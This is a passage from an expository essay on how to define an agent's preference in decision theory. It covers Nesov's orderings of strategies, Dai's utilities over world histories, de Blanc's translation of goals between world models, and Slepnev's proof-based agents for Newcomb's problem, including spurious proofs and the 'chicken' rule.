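Suppose the maximiser controls a factory that is about to melt down a town's bicycles for wire. An agent in that position should start the furnace by the maximiser's standard, but should leave it off and give the bicycles back by the person's standard. The verdicts differ for the same state, so the preferences differ.

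Nesov accepted this as an informal explanation, though it is hard to reconcile with his idea of a boxed agent. When whpearson first offered the notation, Nesov had preferred to compare should(*A*, *A*) with should(*B*, *B*), because a boxed agent has preferences only about its own thoughts and actions. Comparing single actions this way would fail, since a person and a paperclip maximiser might both do well to say good morning. Comparing whole strategies makes more sense, but both agents need the same possible inputs and outputs, or there is no common list of strategies to rank. The small device's four strategies and the thermostat's 27, for example, have none in common.

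The repaired version avoids that restriction by letting the person judge a state they could never be in. To do so, the person needs some idea of what the maximiser is and what its outputs do, and that idea belongs to a model of the world. whpearson also worried about this, because people with simple or mistaken ontologies would be judging what people with accurate ones should do. Nesov answered that programs do not differ in ontology, because each works only with its own computations, even if we can interpret some of those computations as thoughts about an outside world. That explains why a boxed agent's preference about itself is safe from changes in physics, but not how one boxed agent can judge another without relying on the part of its thinking that could be wrong.

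So the criterion works best for agents with the same inputs and outputs. This includes the case Nesov most needed, because the designers of an AI could give it the inputs and outputs of a simulated person and ask whether it has that person's preference. Even for such agents, Nesov expected the question to be uncomputable in general, so no test would settle every case, just as no test can always determine whether two programs give the same output. Some cases could still be proved, the easiest being two copies of the same program.

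### Faults in the machine

When Nesov set out syntactic preference in the spring of 2010, Dai raised another objection. An agent's behaviour reflects what it wants, but also its limited computing power and the errors in its hardware and software. Dai asked how Nesov could separate true preferences from the effects of those defects within a syntactic preference. Dai thought the agent internally works out the best strategy it can from a preference about the real world. If someone could translate that preference directly into one about mathematical structures, they would leave out the defects without having to identify each one.

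Nesov asked how an agent could reason about the corruption of its own hardware if its preference never mentions hardware. He said he had solved this only a few days earlier, and called it his latest conceptual milestone. He answered that human preference is largely about the consequences of actions in the world, which includes a person's own hardware. A person who learns that a tumour is distorting their judgement will usually want a surgeon to remove it. An ordering of strategies already covers this response, because it is part of what the person should do on receiving certain information. A machine with the same ordering would look after its memory chips for the same reason, although nothing in its formal preference would be labelled "my hardware".

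He thought this also dealt with two other worries. Such a machine would avoid computations that are themselves harmful, such as simulating people who suffer and then deleting them. It could also move to better hardware and safely discard the old.

Nesov plausibly explained how an agent that already has the right ordering would protect itself from future faults, but Dai had asked how to find the right ordering in an agent that is faulty now.

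The thermostat with the mistyped sign returns "off" at a reading of 30 degrees because its program text contains the wrong figure for cooling. Someone who wants to copy its preference into a more capable machine has to decide whether the best strategy returns "cool" or "off" at 30 degrees. If they choose "off", the new machine may check its memory and replace worn parts so that it can keep leaving the cooling off in hot rooms. Maintaining its hardware preserves whatever ordering the machine received, including any errors made in copying it.

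Nesov could have taken his idea further, because a person's strategy includes how they respond to being told about their own faults. A donor might give the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, because large numbers all feel alike, then be embarrassed when shown the two figures side by side and ask to change the gifts. If the ordering favours strategies that respond to such correction, the equal gifts count as a mistake without anyone outside having to single them out. This would identify many human errors, perhaps most of the ones we know about.

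A standard based on how an agent responds to correction can't catch errors that also affect that response. If a thermostat with a typo in its program checks its answer by repeating the same calculation, it gets "off" again. A person whose reasoning is deeply flawed may examine the flaw carefully and approve of it. To call that approval a mistake, we would need a standard that doesn't come from the person's responses.

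Nesov's proposal handles limited computing power better than it handles errors. The program that runs out of time and settles on C still stores the ranking that puts A first, so its shortage of time does not affect its preference. But that program has its ranking written out in a separate place, and no human being does. A human ranking would also cover far too many strategies to list, so something much shorter has to generate it, and the obvious candidates, such as "keep the room near 20 degrees", refer to the world. Dai's description of how agents work inside therefore has some force, because the only practical way to produce the ordering may rely on an ontology even if the finished ordering contains none.

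Dai also asked how such an AI would leave anyone better off. He thought the AI would contain exact simulations of people, who would have to build another Friendly AI to work out their preferences, and so on without end. Nesov answered that the AI would look for strategies that were better according to people's preference, rather than do what people do, and would keep that preference from drifting during the search. He added that a person's strategy does not define the person's preference, and that he had never described a way to extract one from the other.

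Another commenter had made the same assumption as Dai, because Nesov kept talking about inputs and outputs. This commenter now took Nesov to be explaining only what kind of object preference is and how such an object could include concerns such as faulty hardware, without saying what analysis would derive an agent's preference from its program. Nesov agreed. He thought his approach at least had a firmer basis, because mathematicians know how to study programs and strategies, whereas nobody had yet made "all mathematical structures" precise. When Dai asked why he was so confident that this was the right approach, Nesov said that he wasn't, and that he didn't know whether it would lead anywhere, but it was the best approach he knew of.

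## Preference as an ordering of world histories

Dai already had an account of preference when Nesov suggested defining it without reference to the world. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a preference is a ranking of complete histories of the world. Because nobody knows for certain which world is real, each item in the ranking includes a history for every candidate world.

Let P1, P2, P3 and so on be the world programs an agent cares about. An *execution history* E1 is a full record of one way P1 might run, E2 does the same for P2, and so on. The agent's preference is a utility function U that assigns a number to each vector

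⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩

containing one history for each program. The agent also needs to predict how the programs will run. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes Dai's "mathematical intuition" as a function M(X, Y, E). This is the probability that the programs would run as the vector E describes if the agent returned output Y on input X. The agent returns the Y for which the following sum, taken over all vectors E, is largest:

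Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

M expresses only logical uncertainty about what the programs do. It contains no probability that P1 rather than P2 is the real world. If the agent has such probabilities, they are part of U.

### When the worlds can be valued separately

Often, what an agent wants to happen in one program does not depend on what happens in the others. Dai points out that U then splits into a probability for each program and a utility for each program's histories. With two programs:

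U(⟨E1, E2⟩) = p1 · u1(E1) + p2 · u2(E2)

Counterfactual mugging fits this form, with a probability of one half for each side of the coin. But U does not have to split, and Dai gave an example in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Someone tosses a coin out of sight and offers a choice of four boxes. Two are clear and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The other two are opaque and cost a penny each. The coin determines which of them holds an apple and which holds an orange. Dai first used one opaque box, then noticed that the argument needs two. P1 is the world where the coin landed heads, and P2 is the world where it landed tails.

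Suppose Ana gives each world a probability of one half, values an apple at 8 and an orange at 4, and subtracts 0.1 for losing a penny. Ben wants the two worlds to contain different fruit. He assigns 9 to any pair of different fruits, even after paying the penny, and 6 to any matching pair.

| Box | Heads (P1) | Tails (P2) | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | apple | apple | 8 | 6 |
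| Clear | orange | orange | 4 | 6 |
| Opaque | apple | orange | 5.9 | 9 |
| Opaque | orange | apple | 5.9 | 9 |

No probabilities and utilities could produce Ben's numbers. If his U split, the two clear boxes together would contribute four terms, one for an apple and one for an orange in each of P1 and P2. The two opaque boxes would contribute the same four terms, less the pennies, so the clear boxes would total at least as much as the opaque ones. This holds for Ana, whose clear boxes total 12 and opaque boxes 11.8, but not for Ben, whose totals are 12 and 18.

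Ben violates the axiom of *Independence*, which holds that what someone prefers in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. One commenter thought no rational agent would pay for an opaque box, because anyone with a penny could toss it to choose between the clear ones. But only someone with a preference like Ben's would want to toss it, whereas Ana would just take the apple.

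Such a preference looks odd if only one of the worlds is real. Dai asked why anyone's wishes for the actual world should depend on events in a world that does not exist. The preference looks more natural when both outcomes happen. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), he describes a person who is copied while asleep. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The goal is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

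Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and nobody knows which. The two people reason identically, so they press the same button. Pressing A leaves both of them unprotected if B is the vaccine that works, while pressing C guarantees that one of them is safe. The value of receiving vaccine A therefore depends on what the other person receives. If every possible world is real, the value of Ben's fruit could similarly depend on what happens in other worlds, so whether his preference makes sense depends partly on what exists.

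### What the weights mean

Even when U can be split into beliefs and values, the agent's choices do not determine how to split it. A commenter described someone who likes bananas twice as much as apples and is indifferent between an apple and a 50 per cent chance of a banana. The person would also be indifferent if they thought the chance was 20 per cent and liked bananas five times as much as apples. Nesov had shown that the two parts can be mixed until it is no longer clear which represents beliefs and which represents values.

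In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considered four things the weights on possible worlds could mean. They might be beliefs about which world is real, or about which world we are in if all of them are real. They might measure how real each world is. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading, that all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much the agent cares about each. He reasoned that any initial choice of weights seems arbitrary, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

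A commenter objected that people could then care only about the worlds where everything goes well for them. A defender of the view answered that people don't have such preferences. Someone who became convinced that every possible world is real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care about the worlds where the tickets lose.

That is a fair answer, but the fourth reading makes errors harder to identify. We would ordinarily say that someone who bets their savings on a lame horse has a false belief about the horse. But if the weights are values, the person may just care most about worlds where the horse wins. Under Dai's account, the bet can still be a mistake if the person's U gives those worlds little weight, but nobody could tell that from the bet alone.

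### A standard separate from behaviour

Dai's account separates preference from actual behaviour because a bad prediction can change what an agent does without changing its U. Suppose Ben's mathematical intuition is wrong about the world programs and assigns a 90 per cent probability to the opaque boxes being empty. If an empty box is worth nothing to him, he expects 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from an opaque box and takes a clear one instead. His choice is wrong by his own utility function, which hasn't changed. Similarly, in the mistyped thermostat, the target of 20 degrees would belong to U and the wrong figure for cooling would belong to M.

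Dai can assign the error to M because he designed an agent with separate, labeled parts. A human brain has no such labels, so someone could instead describe Ben as predicting perfectly and disliking opaque boxes.

Preference in Dai's sense is still about the world, because a history records everything that happens, not just what the agent does. An ordering of histories therefore has more detail than an ordering of strategies. For example, the small device from the previous section might control either a heater or a lamp. Each of those world programs can run in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 vectors of histories. The device's four strategies can produce only four of them, because whatever it does to the heater in one program it also does to the lamp in the other.

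Someone who wants a warm night and a mild day, but no wasted lamplight, puts this vector first:

⟨warm night and mild day, no light at all⟩

None of the four strategies produces it. But if an engineer adds a sensor that can tell a heater from a lamp, the same utility function shows how to use the sensor. An ordering of the original four strategies doesn't rank the new strategies that the sensor makes possible.

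The calculation does work in the other direction. In UDT 1.1, as McAllister sets it out, the agent uses U and a version of M to calculate the expected utility of every strategy, and then ranks the strategies by it. So Dai's kind of preference yields Nesov's, given a way of predicting what the programs will do. But somebody has to specify which programs are on the list and what their histories contain.

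### All mathematical structures

Dai proposed to include every program, which avoids having to choose among them. In January 2010 he told Nesov that an ordering of all possible execution histories of all computations seemed general enough to represent any conceivable preference, except one about universes that no program can compute. Written out in full, the utility function would be infinite, so it would need a compressed description. Nesov worried that we will never be sure of the true laws of the universe. Dai replied that if reality is the running of all programs, there is no uncertainty about its laws, only about which programs contain us. He thought we already understood how to deal with that uncertainty.

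Dai had gone further in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to include universes that no program can compute. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai suggested treating this "Level 4 multiverse" as the default for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule it out. People might also care about mathematical structures directly, in which case it would not matter whether those structures exist physically. The agent's utility function would apply to combinations of sentences in a formal set theory, and the agent would try to make the best combinations true.

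An agent that "optimises mathematics" in Dai's sense affects only mathematical statements whose truth depends on what it decides, and only where it can work out the connection. For example, if program P runs the agent's own algorithm, the truth of "program P prints 7" may depend on the agent's decision, whereas no decision can affect whether 7 is prime.

If the proposal succeeded, a discovery in physics would only give the agent more information about where it is. Dai admitted that making "all mathematical structures" precise seemed really hard, but he saw no reason it should be impossible.

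Nesov thought that any particular foundation for mathematics covers only part of what people could invent. For example, the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether there is an infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can consistently add either answer as an axiom, so two people could draw up different lists of "all" structures. Nesov thought that only the process of discovery can completely define the mathematics we might one day encounter, and that a builder who captured that process might need nothing else. He gave the same answer to Dai's worry about the ultimate nature of reality, and both answers have the same weakness if the process can end in different results.

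Another commenter complained that there is no canonical way to weight all the structures. Equal weights fail even for a simple infinite list with one world for each whole number, because the total is infinite if the weight is positive and zero if it is zero. A common alternative gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Someone replied that the weighting is itself part of preference. This fits Dai's reading of probability as caring, but it means a complete list of structures leaves a large part of the preference unspecified.

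In a LessWrong discussion around 2025, one commenter argued that even a superintelligence could not rule out that our universe is a program that runs every possible program, because such a program is short and consistent with what we see. Another, who was writing a doctorate on the theory of how short programs describe things, replied that we would still have to specify our own place in the multiverse. Similarly, a few words can describe the collection of all strings of 1,000 binary digits, but picking out one of them generally takes about 1,000 digits. The second commenter put the chance of such a multiverse at about a third, and expected a superintelligence to find out that taking it seriously is a mistake. A definition of preference written before anyone finds that out can hardly ignore a possibility that likely.

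The larger difficulty is that a list of structures does not show where to find the things people care about. Someone who wants less pain in the world has to know which patterns in a structure are pain. Dai had listed this translation as an open problem. Under his proposal, somebody has to solve it only once, but for an enormous variety of possible worlds. Nesov had also once assumed that preference could be about the behaviour of programs, though he later moved away from world programs.

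### Translating a goal

Dai's other suggestion was to copy the way people carry their goals over when their picture of the world changes. Nesov thought this could conceivably work. De Blanc also called for research into how people make this adjustment.

People may not have a method that an AI could copy. A later LessWrong post argued that we mostly keep our old picture of the world and our old goals, and add rules for consulting the new physics when we need it. The post called this rather clever, because it lets us help someone who is hurt without first deciding which movements of particles are pain. One reader commented that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. But an AI that replaces its old model can't keep relying on it in this way.

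Another reader doubted that a human concept such as "person" has only one natural extension to cases like partial copies of a mind. A reply suggested asking why one cares about the concept, and continuing until only one extension fits. This may often work, but it isn't guaranteed to produce a single answer.

De Blanc tried to construct a translation mathematically. His agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states, and can take the same actions and receive the same sensory signals in both. He looks for a map that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by those probabilities. To find the map, he also constructs one in the opposite direction and adjusts the two so that each model's predictions can be reproduced as accurately as possible using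 the other. This is done by translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points. It found several solutions, and the best gave the map below. The last column shows the effect of the same map on a different goal, standing on the old square 2.

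| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end still wants to, as most people would expect. The end is easy to translate because the agent can see it in both models. An agent that wanted old square 2 now gives new square 3 about half the value of new square 2. That is a reasonable compromise, though it comes from the shapes of the two models rather than from anything the agent wanted.

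The same limitation affects a goal about something that does not exist. Suppose the old model has two states, "saved" and "lost", which never change and look the same to the agent, and the new model has only one state. De Blanc's criterion matches that state to each of the old ones with probability one half. Every action then has the same value, so the wish to be saved no longer gives the agent a reason to do anything. A person who stops believing in souls often keeps something from the old faith, such as an obligation to the poor. The method cannot find such a replacement because it takes no account of why the agent had the goal.

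De Blanc also considered defining goals entirely by the agent's sensory inputs, since the possible inputs stay the same whatever the world is made of. He rejected this because the inputs are only a proxy for changes in the world, and an agent may try to manipulate them. Nesov's ordering of strategies also still applies if the agent discovers new physics, but it avoids this problem because it ranks what the agent does in response to its inputs. It can therefore rank holding a match to the thermometer near the bottom.

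De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He wanted to introduce the problem to others rather than settle it. The method also starts from a utility function that a programmer has written by hand for a model the programmer understands. Nobody has written one for a human being, so even a perfect method could not translate a person's goal until somebody extracted it from the brain.

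## Preference as a definition of utility

De Blanc and Dai both gave their agents a finished utility function, which assigns a number to every state or history. In September and October 2010, Nesov described an agent that instead starts with a definition of a single number, the utility it will actually receive, and has to work out how that number depends on its own decision. Nesov called this definition the agent's preference.

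He built on a program that Slepnev had written for Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either a closed box or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet agents who take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both leave with $1,000.

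### Newcomb's problem as code

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turns the puzzle into a short program. Action 1 means taking only the closed box, and action 2 means taking both:

```
world():
    open = 1000
    if agent() is 1, closed = 1000000
    otherwise, closed = 0
    if agent() is 1, return closed
    otherwise, return open + closed
```

The program runs `agent` once to predict the choice and again to make it. Both programs are deterministic, and `agent` has access to the full text of both, so it lacks no information about the world.

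Slepnev's `agent` searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() is A, then world() is U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U. Two of these statements are easy to prove, and the agent can do so without examining its own text. Replacing both calls to `agent` in `world` with 1 makes `world` return 1,000,000, and replacing them with 2 makes it return 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and receives the million.

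The agent is deterministic and returns 1, so the statement "agent() is 2" is false. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So "if agent() is 2, then world() is 1000" is true, but so is "if agent() is 2, then world() is ten billion". An agent that found a proof of that last statement would take both boxes.

Suppose the agent could prove two different results for action 2, say 1,000 and 2,000. Since `world` cannot return both, the agent could prove that the agent does not return 2. It could then prove that action 2 yields any sum, including one above a million. If it had time to find that proof, it would return 2, just after proving that it wouldn't. The axioms of arithmetic would then have led to a falsehood. As long as they don't, the agent can't find a second result for action 2.

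A commenter who worked through this argument wondered why the agent couldn't follow it too. The agent would then know that it was going to return 1, and could prove anything about action 2. The commenter later realized that the argument assumes arithmetic is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot complete the argument we use to predict its choice.

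### A predictor with different code

Some readers asked why the agent needs proofs at all. It could run `world` once with every call to `agent` replaced by 1, run it again with every call replaced by 2, and choose the action with the better result. That works here because the calls are labelled. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov changes the problem so that it no longer works. His predictor runs another program, `agent2`, which gives the same output as `agent` but may look nothing like it, just as the thermostat programs `listed` and `search` give the same outputs by different methods:

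```
world2():
    open = 1000
    if agent2() is 1, closed = 1000000
    otherwise, closed = 0
    if agent() is 1, return closed
    otherwise, return open + closed
```

An agent that replaces only the calls to `agent` varies its choice but not the prediction. The first two columns of results below show what it calculates, depending on what it assumes `agent2` returns. The last column shows the result if it first proves that the two programs have the same output.

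| Action | Prediction fixed at 1 | Prediction fixed at 2 | Prediction equal to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, closed box only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2, both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, so the substituting agent takes both. `agent2` also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. Slepnev's agent reaches the last column and takes the closed box if it can prove that the outputs are equal. No general method can guarantee that it will find such a proof.

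Nesov concluded that the statement of a decision problem should not list the places where the agent's decision makes a difference, because even a true list can mislead. In his third version of the problem, the world program receives the agent's action as an input named `action`, while the predictor still runs `agent2`. The problem is the same as before, but the label can lead the solver to treat `action` as the only thing the agent controls. Nesov's remedy is to put the agent's program in place of the input, forget where it went, and work out all the dependencies from scratch.

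After this step the world program has no inputs left, and Nesov calls it a *constant program*. Like the program that adds up 10^100 primes, it has exactly one correct output, which its text determines. The agent can still try to control this output because it doesn't know the number, and its own decision is part of what determines it. The agent usually can't prove "agent() is 1" beforehand, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. Whatever follows from that statement is then true as well, including "world2() is 1000000".

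Nesov used the term *moral argument* for a proved statement that links an action to a result, because proving it gives the agent a reason to act. He called the resulting kind of control *ambient*. The agent influences the result through every part of the program that depends on its decision, wherever that part is, and much of its work is finding where it has this influence.

### From a program to a definition

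In his first draft, an email, Slepnev used the name `utility` for the program he later called `world`. Nesov thought this was close to what he wanted. The program computes how good the actual result is, rather than listing what might happen. He called a fixed program that computes utility a prototype of the notion of preference.

The agent's text includes a definition of utility, and the agent reasons about that definition, even when it describes boxes and money. A commenter named Perplexed complained that `agent` now only made choices, while everything the agent believed or wanted had moved into `world`. Nesov replied that `world` is also part of the agent.

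Another exchange, under Slepnev's post, was about whether preference is a program or the function it computes. A commenter favoured the function, because many programs compute the same one. With limited time, an agent may also prove something about one program that it can't prove about another, even if their results always agree. Nesov answered that a program without inputs computes only one value, and that only the way this value is defined matters, not the value itself.

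For example, the smallest prime number is 2, and 2 may also be the number of cups Ana will wash tonight. If she wants the number of cups to be large, she can wash a third, in which case the number was always going to be 3. If she wants the smallest prime to be large, she can do nothing about it. Someone who knew only that her utility is 2 could not tell which of these she wants. In Frege's terms, her preference is the sense of an expression, and her actual utility is what the expression refers to.

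In October Nesov replaced programs with axioms. The agent now reasons in a formal theory, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers or for sets. Nesov adds two symbols, A for the actual action and U for the actual utility, together with axioms that define each of them. The agent is the definition of A, and its preference is the definition of U. In Newcomb's problem, one moral argument then reads

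A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000

where the arrow means "if … then".

Axioms can express goals that a program could never evaluate by running through events. Suppose a thermostat's utility is 1 if the cellar stays below 30 degrees forever, and 0 otherwise. A program that checked the cellar hour by hour would never finish, so it could never return 1. But a single axiom can state the condition, and the agent may be able to prove that a certain strategy meets it, by showing that the cellar is below 30 degrees now and that if it is below 30 degrees in any given hour, the strategy keeps it there for the next.

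### Why Nesov gave up programs

Nesov explained this change in a thread about whether decision theory needs a notion of the real world. He had assumed, as he thought Dai did, that any preference could be stated in terms of how programs behave. A preference ultimately has to determine the behaviour of the agent's own program, so it seemed natural to describe the environment as programs too.

Ambient decision theory made this less natural because it describes the consequences of a decision with logical theories, and the structures that fit such a theory need not be programs. Nesov considered another reason more important. If the definition of what someone cares about does not mention programs, it is hard to convert into an equivalent preference about programs. Working out what it implies may even be undecidable, meaning that no general method would always give an answer. He therefore wanted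 to leave that work until the agent makes its decisions, so that people could state the preference without finishing the work first.

The other participant doubted that anyone could control an abstraction in the ordinary sense. Whether a person has an odd or even number of eyes open depends on what they do, but few people would say the person controls that parity unless it switched on a light. Nesov replied that the notion of control is used in decision theory only to present the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent's preference can rank them. If people can value abstractions, an account of control has to cover abstractions. He thought people do value them, and said he cared to some tiny extent about Middle Earth, although it doesn't exist.

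The same participant expected preferences about abstractions to "end in tears", because they would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov admitted that he had hoped to avoid this by limiting preference to programs, but his investigation had returned him to the harder problem. The participant also predicted that extending human decision-making to all mathematical structures would produce many rival theories with different practical advice. Nesov's new definition doesn't prevent this, because it specifies only the form of a preference. Any collection of axioms that defines U qualifies, so someone still has to find the right ones.

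### What the agent must not know

Nesov also had a more technical reason for saying that only the definitions matter. If the agent learned the value of A or U while it still had time to search for proofs, it could no longer compare its options.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has proved that A = 2. It follows that A = 1 is false, so the agent can prove

A = 1 ⇒ U = 10,000,000,000

This moral argument gives a higher utility than any non-spurious one, so the agent returns 1. Then A = 1, which contradicts the agent's proof that A = 2. A consistent agent therefore never proves what it will do while it still has enough time to prove such arguments about the alternatives.

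Learning the utility too early causes the same problem in slightly more steps. Suppose the agent proves that U = 1,000, and then legitimately proves that A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000. If A = 1, then U has two different values, which is impossible. So A = 1 must be false, and the agent can again prove that action 1 brings ten billion.

An outside observer with unlimited time can prove both values by running the programs and seeing what they return. The agent has to stop searching and act before it can prove them. Until it acts, it can't prove which actions it won't take, so those actions look to it like real possibilities.

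### Deriving the utility function

Nesov's agent has to derive its utility function from the definitions of A and U. He calls F a *utility function* if it meets two conditions:

- The agent can prove that F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent can prove which number F(X) is.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Without the second condition, a function that assigns U to every action would also qualify. The agent could prove that this function gives the right result for A, but couldn't compare the actions because it doesn't know what U is.

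Only one function can meet both conditions for a given set of actions. Suppose F and G both met them but gave different values for some action X. The agent could then prove that if A = X, U equals both F(X) and G(X). It could therefore prove that A is not X, and so prove any claim about what follows if A = X, which a consistent agent with time left cannot do. Only the value for the actual action corresponds to a utility that anyone receives, since the values for the other actions come from the definitions.

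The model has no observations, but Nesov suggested treating a whole strategy as the action. The small heating device from the earlier section has four strategies to choose from. Suppose its definition of U gives 2 points for a warm night and 1 point for a mild day. From this and the heater's world program, the device can derive the following function:

| Strategy | Night | Day | F |
|---|---|---|---|
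| A | warm | mild | 3 |
| B | warm | stifling | 2 |
| C | cold | mild | 1 |
| D | cold | stifling | 0 |

This is the ordering A, B, C, D, which the earlier version of Nesov's theory had to take as given. But the short definition that generates it mentions nights and days, so the ontology problem returns.

The new version also makes it easier to say that two different machines share a preference. Suppose a second machine has the same definition of U but controls a window as well as the heater. It has more strategies than the first, so the two machines cannot have the same ordering of strategies, but each can derive its own utility function from the shared definition. A third machine with no influence on the room would have the same preference too, although it would derive a function that gives every action the same value.

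The commenter who wanted preference to be a function was therefore partly right, since the agent does compare its actions using a function. But that function depends on both the preference and the particular agent. Identifying preference with the exact text of the definition is also a problem, because swapping two lines in `world` might change nothing about what any action leads to, and nobody would say that the agent now wanted something else. Treating two definitions as the same preference whenever they provably define the same number would be too loose. Running `world` to the end proves that it returns 1,000,000, so the whole program would express the same preference as the instruction "return 1000000". Nesov needs something less detailed than the text and more detailed than the value, but he did not say exactly what.

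### True arguments for bad actions

So far, the agent has found honest moral arguments such as "if I take both boxes, I get 1,000". Nothing yet guarantees that it will. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent relies on a module like Dai's "mathematical intuition", which assigns 99 per cent to each of these:

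- If the action is 1, the result is 1.
- If the action is 2, the result is 5.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. Checking the faulty module for false statements would therefore not have exposed the fault. Slepnev commented that such a module can be completely truthful and evil at the same time, since a statement about an action can be true even if nobody could have proved it before the agent decided.

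Arguments like the first one are called *spurious*. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes how they could also mislead an agent that relies on proofs. In Newcomb's problem, a contrived proof system might begin its list of theorems with "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000". An agent that acted on the first arguments it saw would take both boxes, which would make both statements true. So the order in which an agent reaches its conclusions can change what it does, even if its logic is correct.

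The logician Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, according to Slepnev, who constructed a full example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Another program hands the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the following statement:

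If the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5.

The program that supplies the proof searches only for a proof of X. If it finds one, the agent accepts it and takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because action 1 yields 5, and the second half is true because the agent took action 1. So if X is provable, X is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this implication.

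By *Löb's theorem*, if a proof system that includes enough arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. So a consistent system can prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. Most people expect it to be able to do so for every statement, since the conditional amounts only to trusting the system's own proofs. In Slepnev's example the system can prove the conditional, so it can prove X. The program finds that proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

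Nesov remarked that anyone who takes such a program's output seriously can be argued "into doing anything at all". The program gives the agent only valid proofs, but it rejects the honest ones and keeps searching until it finds the one it was written to find. An ordinary search accepts any proof, so it is usually safer, but Slepnev noted that it could also find a spurious proof by accident. If the world program performs a long calculation before it returns 10, the honest proof has to cover that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it. An agent designed to look first at actions with short proofs may then find the spurious one.

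### Playing chicken

One repair adds a rule to the agent's program. If the agent ever proves that it will not take a certain action, it must take that action at once. The rule is never triggered if the agent's proof system proves only true statements, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. For example, a self-driving car that proved it would not drive into the river would have to drive into the river, so the system can't contain that proof. The rule therefore keeps the agent from ruling out any of its options in advance.

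In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev used this rule in an idea that he credited to Nesov and himself. The agent has access to a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will eventually stop. Since a program can search through all possible proofs of a statement and stop when it finds one, the oracle also shows which statements have proofs. The agent follows three steps:

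1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. For each action, find a utility that the system proves the action would bring. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that action 1 brings 1,000,000 and action 2 brings 1,000. Suppose it also proved that action 1 brings 42. The two results for action 1 contradict each other, so the system would prove that the agent does not take action 1. By the first step, the agent would then take action 1, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, each action has exactly one provable utility, and the agent takes the closed box.

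The rule also protects the agent from the proof in Slepnev's later example. The text of that world program shows that the agent gets 10 if it does not take action 1. If the system could also prove X, which puts the maximum at 5, it would follow that the agent takes action 1 and so does not take action 2. The agent would then take action 2, making X false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove X about this agent.

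Nobody can build a halting oracle, but an ordinary computer can apply the rule to proofs up to a fixed length. Nesov discussed a finite version in which the agent first searches for short proofs that it will not take some action, and takes the action if it finds one. Any spurious proof must then be long. If the limit on this first search is high enough, the agent will find the genuine proofs before any spurious ones. To set the limit, the designer has to know roughly how long the genuine proofs are, which is easy for Newcomb's problem but hard for almost anything else.

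The method has other limits even with an oracle. The agent gives up if some action has no provable utility, and Slepnev did not want to call it optimal in such worlds, which often arise when several players with different payoffs interact. A follow-up post, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, pointed out that the third step requires the agent to compare utilities, which is straightforward for fractions but can fail for real numbers, whose decimals may run on without any pattern. The post proposed an alternative without an oracle, but Slepnev was dissatisfied with it because it depended on an arbitrary time limit.

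The problem remained after the forum discussions. Benson-Tilsen (2014) restated Slepnev's model and the problem of spurious arguments, and still assumed a halting oracle. A commenter later reported that a version in provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, needs neither the rule nor the oracle.

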